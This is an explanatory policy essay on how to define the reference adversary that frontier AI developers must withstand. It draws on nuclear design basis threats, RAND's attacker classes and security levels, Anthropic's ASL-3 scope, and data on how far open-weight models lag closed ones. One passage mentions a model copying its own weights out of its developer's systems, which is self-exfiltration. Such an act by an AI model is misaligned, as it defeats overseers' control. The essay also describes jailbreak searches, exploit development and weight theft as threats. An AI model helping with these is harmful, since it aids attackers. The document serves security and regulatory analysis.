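# AI-assisted attackers and the reference adversary for frontier AI models

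## What a reference adversary is and how AI changes the attacker

A reference adversary is the attacker, described in a rule or standard, that safeguards must withstand. Nuclear regulators have used the idea for decades and call their version the design basis threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance page *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* defines it as a description of what insiders and outsiders could do if they tried to steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. Operators design their protection to meet that description, and regulators judge the protection by it.

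Anyone who wants to regulate frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, faces a similar problem. Criminals may want to misuse these models and spies may want to steal them, so a rule that requires protection has to specify which attackers the protection must stop. The nuclear rules show one way to do this, but they rest on an assumption about attackers that does not hold for AI.

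### Why regulators name an attacker

Whether a facility is secure depends on who is attacking it. A fence that keeps out a trespasser will not stop a truck full of explosives. An operator told only to be secure cannot tell when it has done enough, and an inspector cannot judge the result, since any plant fails against a large enough army and almost any plant passes against a lone vandal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes in its *Threat Assessment* how it decides how much physical protection is enough. It follows intelligence on potential adversaries and sets the design basis threat accordingly.

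Once a regulator has described the attacker, it can stage the attack. Every commercial nuclear plant site faces a mock assault once every three years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Inspectors study the site's security plan and design commando-style raids on its likely weak points, and the guards try to keep the raiders away from key equipment. Military advisers from US Special Operations Command help to evaluate both sides. Plant operators used to recruit the raiders from their own guards, other companies' guards and state police, which made the exercises inconsistent. Results from two plants are hard to compare if the plants faced different attackers. The NRC now requires a force that trains to a single standard of fitness, tactics and firearms skill.

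The description makes the duty enforceable as well. Each operator designs its own defence and sets it out in security plans, which the NRC reviews and approves. The description also limits the operator's main duty. Under IAEA guidance (2021), the state's contingency plan has to cover threats beyond the design basis, though the operator may still have to help.

A regulator can instead prescribe specific security measures, such as barriers or alarms. The IAEA suggests this for materials and sites where an attack would do less harm. The regulator still needs an idea of the attacker to choose the measures.

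### What the nuclear design basis threat contains

The public part of the American design basis threat is in the Code of Federal Regulations at 10 CFR 73.1. It describes nearly identical attackers for two crimes, the sabotage of a plant and the theft of weapons-usable nuclear material.

These attackers have military training and skills, and are willing to kill or be killed. They know enough about the plant to identify its critical equipment. They carry explosives, incapacitating agents and silenced automatic weapons that are accurate at long range, and they may come by land or water. An insider may help them passively, by providing information, or actively, by letting them in, disabling alarms or joining the fight. Apart from this assault, the plant must protect against an internal threat, a vehicle bomb on land and another on water. The last item is a cyber attack, which is listed without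 further detail.

*Nuclear Power Plants*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the threat in terms of the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, but the number is secret. The public rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), instead lists the formations a plant must be ready for: one group through one entry point, several groups through several, a mix of groups and individuals, or individuals through separate entry points. The rule also omits the size of the vehicle bombs and the exact types of weapon. Those details are in separate documents, open only to people with clearance and a need to know.

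Citizens' groups and the nuclear industry both objected to this arrangement. Some commenters called it secret rulemaking, because the NRC could change the hidden details without telling the public. The industry wanted the secret documents to be formally part of the rule. The NRC (2007) replied that the public text contains every legal requirement and that the rest is guidance on how to comply.

To choose the number of attackers, NRC staff analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years and compared the group sizes with earlier analyses to look for long-term trends. They also studied the few known attacks on protected sites and terrorists' own training manuals. The choice also required judgement. Some commenters wanted plants to face 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The NRC pointed out that one official report described that day as four separate but coordinated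 hijackings, while another treated it as a single act by four teams.

The NRC set the threat at the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against, rather than at the worst case, so the limit depends partly on what the defender can do. Private guards are not allowed to own the heaviest weapons, and the agency thought it unreasonable to require a defence that only such weapons could provide. For example, about 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule asked for steel barriers or similar shields against aircraft, but the NRC refused because it considered active defence against aircraft the job of the military and other federal agencies. It relied instead on measures that plants must take to limit the damage from a crash.

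In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad loosening of its security rules. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" and give operators more freedom over how they meet the standard. The commissioners had already declared the two phrases equivalent in 2016. Security at power reactors would still be judged against the attacker described in 10 CFR 73.1.

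### The exclusion of enemy states

A second rule excludes some attackers because of who they are. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13, 1967) exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing special protection against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

The rule grew out of a dispute over a power company's plan to build two reactors at Turkey Point, Florida, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, feared an attack from Cuba. He argued that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, should consider the danger between 1970 and 2011, when the reactors would be running, rather than the danger in 1967. The Commission refused to hear the argument and made its refusal a general rule.

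The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) and set out the Commission's three reasons for it. First, a civilian company cannot foresee how an enemy state will attack or design a plant to survive it. Second, the military traditionally deals with such attacks, and all citizens share the burden. Third, the relevant facts are largely secret, and public hearings are a poor place to discuss the rest. The court accepted that requiring companies to prove a plant would be protected against foreign enemies for its whole life could stifle civilian nuclear power. The new rules for advanced reactors contain the same exclusion, in the Code of Federal Regulations section *Attacks and destructive acts*.

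American nuclear law therefore limits the attackers a plant must defend against in two ways. The enemy-state rule identifies attackers by who they are. A reference adversary defined this way, for example as a criminal group or a state agency, is actor-based. The design basis threat describes attackers by their skills, numbers and equipment, so it is capability-based. The NRC insists that the two limits are distinct, since an attack can exceed the design basis threat whether or not an enemy state is behind it.

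### The premise behind the nuclear rules

Both rules assume that running a reactor does not make attackers stronger. Generating electricity does not improve their training or weapons. Threats to nuclear plants do change, and the NRC toughened its design basis threat after September 2001, but the causes lay outside the industry. Analysts can therefore use past attacks to estimate how strong the next one could be, without worrying that the reactors they license have made attackers more capable.

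Theft is a partial exception. Stolen plutonium could give a group a weapon it could not otherwise have, so theft has its own design basis threat. But the group must first succeed in stealing the plutonium, since the plant's ordinary, lawful operation still does nothing to help it.

### Three ways in which AI models strengthen attackers

A developer trains a frontier AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well at writing, programming and other tasks. The developer then sells access to the model or, if it is an open-weight model, publishes the weights for anyone to download. Attackers can then use the model, just as programmers and scientists do. An AI-assisted attacker is a person or group that uses AI models to do part or most of the work of an attack.

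Attackers can use AI to search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to help with dangerous requests despite its developer's safeguards. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and limiting who has access. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Finding one by hand can take a lot of trial and error. A capable model can do some of that work, so people may use one model to defeat the safeguards of another.

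Exploit development is another relevant skill. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which the software's maker has no fix yet. Writing exploits has long required scarce expertise, which limited the number of people who could carry out the most serious attacks. The skill overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and debugging, so a developer that improves its model for paying programmers is likely to make it better at writing exploits too, even if it doesn't intend to.

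An attacker can also steal a model's weights. The weights are data, and a thief who copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. Training the model to refuse offers little lasting protection, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain it. The developer cannot take the copy back. AI can help with such a theft chiefly because breaking into a company's computers depends partly on exploits, so progress in AI-assisted exploits also makes weight theft easier.

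### The feedback loop

Suppose a developer tests model A's safeguards against current attackers and then releases it. Some attackers start using A. They may not need a jailbreak for many of the tasks they want done, since much of the work in an attack resembles legitimate programming.

A year later the developer finishes model B. People trying to jailbreak B or steal its weights can now use A to help them, which the people who attacked A could not do. If they fail, they can still use B as ordinary customers, with its safeguards in place. If they find a jailbreak, they get help from B that the developer meant to withhold, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. If they steal the weights, they have a permanent copy of B without any safeguards, possibly before its public release. Whoever builds model C then faces attackers who can use B.

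One developer's release can equip the attackers of every other developer, and an open-weight release does so permanently. A licensee could therefore follow all its own rules and still face a stronger attacker each year. Nuclear plants don't have this problem, because a new reactor in Georgia doesn't make the attackers of a plant in Florida more capable.

We still need evidence on how strong the loop is. Developers can also use A to test B's safeguards and find flaws in their own computers, and they may gain more from it than attackers do. Much depends on the capability gap, the difference in measured ability between the attacking model and the model under attack. An attacker with only last year's public model is weaker than one who has stolen this year's model.

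Even a modest loop would cause problems for the nuclear method, though. A statistical study of past attacks describes people who lacked the newest models. Similarly, a system that passed a mock attack last spring may not withstand the attackers of this autumn. The enemy-state exclusion is also weaker here, because it works best where states can do things that private groups cannot. If a small group can get some of a state's skill from a model, its identity is a poorer guide to the danger it poses.

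Views differ on whether a fixed definition of the attacker can hold when the regulated product makes attackers stronger. One view is that it can, provided the rule defines attackers by who they are, as the research organisation RAND's five classes do, and does not specify their tools. Another is that the rule should state what attackers can do, including with AI models, and that regulators should revise it as the models improve. A third is that any description of the attacker will eventually fail, so a licence should depend on something else, such as how much harm would follow if the safeguards broke.

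## The case for a fixed definition based on who the attacker is

The main argument for an actor-based definition of the reference adversary is that its wording does not have to change as attackers get better every year. For example, a licence could require a developer to withstand criminal syndicates without listing their tools. A syndicate with a new AI model is still a syndicate, so the developer would still have to keep it out.

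A capability-based definition might instead require the developer to withstand anyone who can find a zero-day exploit within a month, whether that person works for a spy agency or is a student. Suppose a new model makes everyone faster. A student who could never find such an exploit can now find one in a month, so the definition covers the student for the first time. A syndicate that used to need a month now needs a day, so the definition no longer describes its full strength. An actor-based definition that names syndicates would still cover the syndicate, however fast it became, but would not cover the student.

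### What a fixed definition makes possible

Security takes a long time to build, so developers need to know years ahead whom they are building it against. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) advises organisations that may one day need protection from strong states to start planning now for special buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* contains a design for data centres that would resist the most advanced states. Such data centres would be hard to design if the definition of those attackers changed every few months.

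Developers can also budget for a known attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of rules the company wrote for itself, specifies which attackers must not be able to steal the weights of certain models. Anthropic expected that stopping them would occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. When it put these protections into effect in May 2025, 5.2% of its staff worked on security and related tasks, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It had also added more than 100 security controls.

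A fixed attacker also gives inspectors something to test against. Much as the NRC requires a standard force for its mock attacks on nuclear plants, a regulator can hire specialists to play the syndicate and compare the results between developers. RAND researchers who studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards listed clear requirements, compliance checks and means of enforcement among the foundations of a working system. Checking and enforcement are easier if the requirement stays the same from when a developer designs its defences to when they are inspected.

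The last advantage is equal treatment of developers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues for common security levels. General cybersecurity frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements, which RAND considered reasonable when a company is mainly responsible for its own finances. But two companies can reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker, and with frontier AI the public may suffer if one of them requires too little. A shared definition prevents a developer from saving money by assuming a less capable attacker than its competitors do.

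### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND built its scale with the help of more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale's five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, rank attacks by the resources behind them.

| Class and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
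| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
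| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Each class covers operations comparable to or weaker than the one described. OC3 is the most varied, since it includes terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees as well as criminal gangs. RAND grouped them because defending robustly against any of them takes a similar investment, though some of the measures differ. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

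RAND defines each category by the attacker's people, time and money. The titles sound purely actor-based, but they are examples, and the description of resources overrides them. A gang with the staff and budget of an intelligence agency would therefore not be OC3. RAND's scale is a hybrid that measures attackers by their resources and does not specify their tools.

RAND then counted 38 ways of stealing model weights, in nine categories that include digital, physical and human methods. Experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with basic security. Eight of the 38 scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5.

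These ratings helped RAND to sort protective measures into five security levels, one for each class of attacker. A measure generally belongs in the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the attack it prevents, although RAND also adjusted the lists on expert advice. The levels are cumulative:

- **SL1** should stop amateurs. It relies on commercial security products, multifactor authentication and basic staff training.
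- **SL2** should stop most opportunistic professionals. The developer applies industry best practice everywhere, keeps the weights on servers instead of staff devices and brings in outside reviewers.
- **SL3** should stop syndicates and insiders. Fewer people can reach the weights, and they must work through software that makes copying harder. The developer needs two independent layers of security.
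- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading states. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system, and the number of independent layers rises to four.
- **SL5** is a level at which a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and there are eight independent layers.

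RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They reproduced the five attacker definitions unchanged, counted 44 ways of obtaining insights, and proposed five matching levels of protection. A developer may choose different levels for its weights and its insights. The attacker definitions had stayed the same through two years of rapid AI progress, although RAND had to write new protective measures for insights.

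None of the five definitions mentions AI. The 2026 report does treat AI systems as a route of attack. A company's coding assistant might reveal secrets to employees who should not see them, and an attacker might corrupt training data so that a model leaks information. Both are weaknesses in the developer's own AI systems, whereas an AI-assisted attacker uses a model to carry out the attack. In 2024 RAND warned more generally that new knowledge and infrastructure would probably make existing attacks more accessible, and that the feasibility of some could change substantially.

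### Whether the definition updates itself

Suppose a licence issued in 2024 requires a developer to withstand criminal syndicates, and by 2026 the syndicates use AI models. The regulator does not have to amend the licence. The specialists who play the syndicate in a test use whatever tools syndicates now use, so defences that worked in 2024 may no longer pass, and the developer is responsible for updating them. A list of capabilities from 2024 would be easier to evade, since a developer could argue that an AI-assisted attack was not on it.

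Anthropic combined a named list of attackers with reviews of this kind. Its 2025 policy requires a plan for revising the threat model over time, and company leaders must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

The weakness of an actor-based definition is that somebody has to find out what syndicates can do now. RAND cautions that publicly known attacks are only a subset of all attacks, and that most advanced intruders go undetected for years. A regulator that relies on known attacks will therefore learn late what syndicates can do. If it instead tries to predict what they can do with the latest models, it has to describe their abilities, which an actor-based definition was supposed to avoid. That description would then appear in the testers' instructions instead of the licence.

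Developers and inspectors also need a list of controls, and such a list can become outdated. RAND expected its own benchmarks to need correction over time.

### The same group in 2024 and 2026

A group of ten experienced criminals with the tools of 2024, $1 million and four months to steal a model's weights is a typical OC3 attacker. RAND's experts judged eight kinds of attack to be beyond such a group, so a developer aiming for SL3 could leave out measures needed only against those eight.

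In 2026 the group has the same people, money and time, but also has current AI models. Suppose the models raise its score on one of the eight attacks from 1 to 2. Under RAND's sorting rule, the measure that prevents this attack now belongs in SL3 instead of SL4. The licence still requires the developer to withstand a syndicate, and the developer has every control on the 2024 list for SL3. An inspector who works from that list will pass the developer, even though the group can now try an attack that the list does not cover.

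SL3 has some margin against this. RAND advises developers at that level to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, including zero-days, and an attacker who gets through one of the two independent layers may still be stopped by the other. Some attacks also depend little on the attacker's skill. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several as feasible even for amateurs because they rely on mistakes by the defender, which developers at every level already have to guard against.

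AI could also move attackers into a higher class. An OC3 syndicate of ten people working for four months supplies 40 person-months of labour, while an OC4 operation of 100 people working for a year supplies 1,200. To match OC4, AI would have to multiply the syndicate's output by 30, which means doing about 97% of the total work. Similarly, an OC2 hacker working alone for six weeks supplies about 1.4 person-months, so AI would have to multiply that person's output by nearly 30 to match the syndicate. These calculations treat all labour as interchangeable, but an amateur's extra hours cannot replace rare expertise. A model that supplies that expertise could help an attacker far more than the number of hours it saves would suggest.

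A model also can't give a syndicate a state's legal cover or ability to intercept communications. The syndicate might match an intelligence agency at finding software flaws but remain far behind it at everything else. RAND's scale fits such a group poorly, because it ranks skill, staff, money and access together, and each class by definition has all the abilities of the classes below it.

A lone hacker belongs in OC2 by RAND's title for the category, but moves up to OC3 by its definition once the operation is comparable to the work of ten professionals. RAND doesn't specify whether those professionals have the tools of 2024 or of today. A hacker with a strong model may have moved up to OC3 compared with professionals in 2024, but may still be in OC2 compared with professionals who use the same model, even though the danger to the developer has grown. A licence that named only syndicates would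 not cover the hacker. How often AI gives people this much help is an empirical question.

The definition also doesn't limit the number of attackers. RAND's scores describe a single operation, but the chance that at least one operation succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% with ten attempts and 64% with fifty. AI could therefore increase a developer's risk by allowing more groups to run OC3 operations, even if the strongest group got no stronger.

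### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic designed for models with certain dangerous abilities. One is the ability to significantly help people who have basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed the protections.

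Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect that month, requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against theft of the weights by most attackers. Anthropic put these groups in scope:

- hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- employees, if they have no access to systems that process model weights
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

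It left out state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically. It also left out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop novel attacks using zero-days. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. Employees with access to the systems that process weights, and insiders compromised by a state, are also out of scope.

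The list largely defines attackers by who they are, but Anthropic had to mention capabilities to separate those in scope from those excluded. It divided state programmes by their methods and defined the strongest private groups partly by what they can do. AI could make this distinction less clear. For example, a criminal group with no state backing could use a model to develop a novel zero-day attack. It would still be in scope as a criminal group, but it would have an ability that Anthropic associated with the ten excluded groups.

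The better reading keeps the group in scope, because the group lacks state-level resources and the reason for the exclusion does not apply to it. Criminals who have become good hackers with the help of AI may know nothing about biology, so a stolen model could still make them much more dangerous. On this reading, ASL-3 becomes stricter without any change of wording, as one would expect from the argument for actor-based definitions. Anthropic would have to stop a kind of attack that it had expected only from groups outside the standard.

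### The dispute over sophisticated insiders

Version 2.2 was the first to exclude some employees. In it, Anthropic distinguished sophisticated insiders, who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, from basic insiders, who have neither. Only basic insiders are in scope. RAND's SL3 covers OC3 insiders, and its example of one is a senior member of the research team, who may well have such access and so may be out of scope for ASL-3.

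The new version took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3. Critics objected to both the timing and the substance. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights, so outsiders could not tell whether the exclusion covered a few engineers or much of the technical staff. Critics also thought the exclusion weakened the promise about criminals, since hackers often break into an employee's account and use that employee's access. RAND similarly says that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who impersonate them.

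Anthropic defended the change by arguing that theft accounts for little of the risk that amateurs will use a model to make weapons. The critics replied that others might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons, and that it could then spread to people who would misuse it.

A second argument concerned people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose computers run Anthropic's models. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the model weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. Habryka thought this must include teams at the hosting companies, and that Anthropic probably could not stop them because an executive there could arrange physical access to the machines.

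Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the ASL-3 protections to cloud environments as it does everywhere else, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee thought Habryka's scenario was unlikely and out of scope. The employee defined an insider as anyone with authorised access, including people at a partner company. Habryka answered that most readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and that the broader meaning might exclude thousands of people whom readers expected the policy to cover. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

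The employee had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights, but the policy refers to access to systems that process the weights. Many data-centre workers might be able to reach such a machine without being authorised to access the weights. The employee counted these workers as in scope and believed that Anthropic was well protected against them. Habryka doubted this because an attacker can do a lot with physical access to hardware. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the details of the protections were secret.

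Both sides used the same fixed list. An executive at a hosting company who steals the weights for an employer could count both as part of a corporate espionage team, which is in scope, and as a sophisticated insider, who is not. The policy has no rule for which label takes priority. The NRC also keeps some details of its reference adversary secret, but its inspectors can see them and judge whether a plant complies. Anthropic wrote its own definition, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. The employee who had debated Habryka promised to press for clearer wording in the next version, and in 2026 Anthropic redesigned the policy.

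## The case for updating the definition as AI improves

An actor-based licence does not specify the attacker's tools, so someone must decide which AI models, if any, the specialists who play the attacker in a test may use. The case for an updating definition is that the rule should specify this. The regulator would set a fixed procedure for describing the attacker, and the description would change as AI improves.

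Most of the description could stay the same for years, for example "ten experienced professionals with €1 million and several months". Only the part about their AI models has to change, and a version written in June 2026 would have been badly out of date by September. The Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June and published the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, on August 28. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Z.ai reported scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

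A regulator could revise the definition on fixed dates, or whenever an important new model or incident appears. It could also avoid the need for these revisions by defining the attacker as having the best open-weight model available at the time, or a model some months ahead of it.

### Revision on fixed dates

When reviews happen on fixed dates, the regulator decides what to change, usually after consulting developers and outside experts. Some companies already review their own rules on a schedule. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for instance, Meta promises a review at least once a year.

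The main drawback of updating the definition is the work each review takes. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts spent nine months leading the drafting of its safety and security chapter. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, which could be less thorough than the original drafting. With a regular schedule, developers also know when their duties may change.

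If reviews come every two years, the description of the attacker is a year old on average. A developer can take advantage of this by having a new model assessed just before a review, so that inspectors judge it against the old description. The regulator can limit this by making approvals expire soon after each review.

### Revision after a new model or an incident

A trigger shortens the delay. For example, the regulator might reopen the description when a model beats the previous best by a set margin on a cybersecurity test, or when attackers do something the description does not cover.

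Much depends on who decides that a trigger event has occurred. Under the EU code, the developer largely decides. It must reassess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework is no longer adequate. A developer that doesn't look hard for such grounds may never find them. Government testers have less reason to avoid looking, and they can work quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment of GLM-5.3 just 20 days after the weights were released.

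Testers may get little warning. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks before publishing them, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The framework did not cover open models as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

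Triggers also require testers to examine every model that might qualify, and developers cannot predict when their duties will change. Between June and December 2026, companies released at least four major open-weight models: GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. A sensitive trigger would reopen the definition every couple of months. A less sensitive one would miss a series of small improvements that add up to a large one, and a developer could release its improvements in small steps to avoid setting it off.

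Incidents are harder to define than test scores. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But defenders who find flaws first also disclose them. More disclosures show that someone can find more flaws, but they are weaker evidence of what a criminal group can do with those flaws.

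### Which AI model the attacker should have

The definition should assume, at a minimum, that the attacker has the full capabilities of open-weight models, since anyone can download these models and often remove their safeguards. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. They barely hindered the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, when it evaluated recent open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their result fits what AISI found with other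 open-weight models.

AI can let attackers do a lot for little money. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Even the lone professional in RAND's OC2 class, with a budget of $10,000, could afford several.

Attackers can also use commercial models in breach of their terms. These models are stronger, but the attacker has to get past the safeguards and may lose the account. How often attackers succeed may depend on the capability gap between the models involved. Under a sensible definition, the attacker could use commercial models for any work the safeguards allow, and for forbidden work only where testers have found a working jailbreak.

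A state may have its own models that no regulator can download and test. These models matter mainly for RAND's two highest classes, OC4 and OC5. A regulator that leaves defense against hostile states to the military, as the NRC does, can also exclude those states' models from the definition.

The last candidate is the regulated model itself. After its release, customers can use it to look for ways around its own safeguards or to attack its developer's computers. Before release, some employees have access to it but outsiders do not, and the model could also act on its own. The EU code counts a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems as an insider threat. Before release, only the developer and any testers it gives access to can find out how much the model would help an attacker.

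A definition that names a model should also state a computing budget, because the model's strength depends on how much computing the attacker buys. The research group Lyptus Research measured models' time horizons on cyber tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a stated probability. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours when it could process two million tokens (short pieces of text) and 10.5 hours when it could process ten million, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

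### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag of open-weight models is the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open-weight model does now. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months as of October 16, 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. The best closed models in October scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

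In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index to calculate that the lag in overall ability was 93 days on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model on the index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The two figures probably differ mainly because they measure different skills. Epoch's index of general ability also gave a shorter lag, averaging four months between January and May 2026, than its cybersecurity index. The lag varies even within cybersecurity. According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, but behind both at exploiting them. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks, although it considered the second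 result weaker evidence.

The models and dates differ too. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, after Epoch's analysis. Epoch and Raschka both count the lag up to the date of their analysis, so it grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka's figure was only 64 days when the Kimi weights came out. AISI counts from one release date to another, which helps to explain why its range for cybersecurity, four to seven months, starts lower than Epoch's. Counted that way, Epoch's scores put GLM-5.3 about four to six months behind. The counting method does not explain the difference between Epoch's and Raschka's figures, since both use the same one.

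Whether the lag is shrinking is unclear. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in cybersecurity for most of 2025, so the lag has narrowed on its tests. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. A rule on weight theft should use the cybersecurity figure, because a thief needs hacking skill more than general ability.

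### An attacker with the best open-weight model

A rule could state that the attacker has whichever open-weight model is best at cybersecurity on the day of the test, as ranked by a benchmark the regulator chooses. The definition would then update automatically whenever anyone published a stronger model, so a release by Z.ai in China could change an American developer's duties overnight. This would accurately reflect what attackers have, because they can download the model the same day, though it seems odd for a legal duty to change this way.

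The testing is cheap. Regulators and developers can download the same model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The same attack cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison. Fixing the weaknesses a new model exposes would cost developers far more.

Developers could game the rule by arguing for the test on which open-weight models look weakest. A company that both publishes open-weight models and sells closed ones could also time an open-weight release to burden its competitors. The definition would still understate the abilities of attackers who make good use of commercial models.

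### An attacker some months ahead

The regulator could correct for this by assuming the attacker has a model some months ahead of the best open-weight one. This would also give developers time to prepare, since protections built today have to work until the next revision takes effect.

The margin should be at least as long as the time between revisions plus the time developers get to comply. If the regulator revises the definition every three months and gives developers three months to comply, it needs a margin of six months. If it revises the definition yearly instead, it needs 15 months.

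A margin of six months is close to the current lag in cybersecurity, so today's best closed models can stand in for the attacker's future model. Testers would need versions without safeguards, which only the models' developers can supply. No publicly available model is strong enough for a margin of 15 months, so the regulator would have to extrapolate.

If the definition depended on a forecast of AI progress, developers would have a reason to argue for the slowest plausible trend. Lyptus found that time horizons on cyber tasks had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Over 15 months, a three-hour horizon would grow to about nine hours at the slower rate and 19 at the faster one. A regulator that overestimates progress makes developers pay for protection against attackers who do not exist yet, and may set a standard that no developer can meet.

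### One definition at three dates

Suppose the reference adversary is ten experienced professionals with several months, €1 million and the open-weight model that is best at cybersecurity. The wording never changes, but the attacker does:

| Date | The attacker's model | Closed models of about the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks; Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long simulated attacks |
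| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| April 2027 (projected) | Not yet released | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the leaders in October 2026 |

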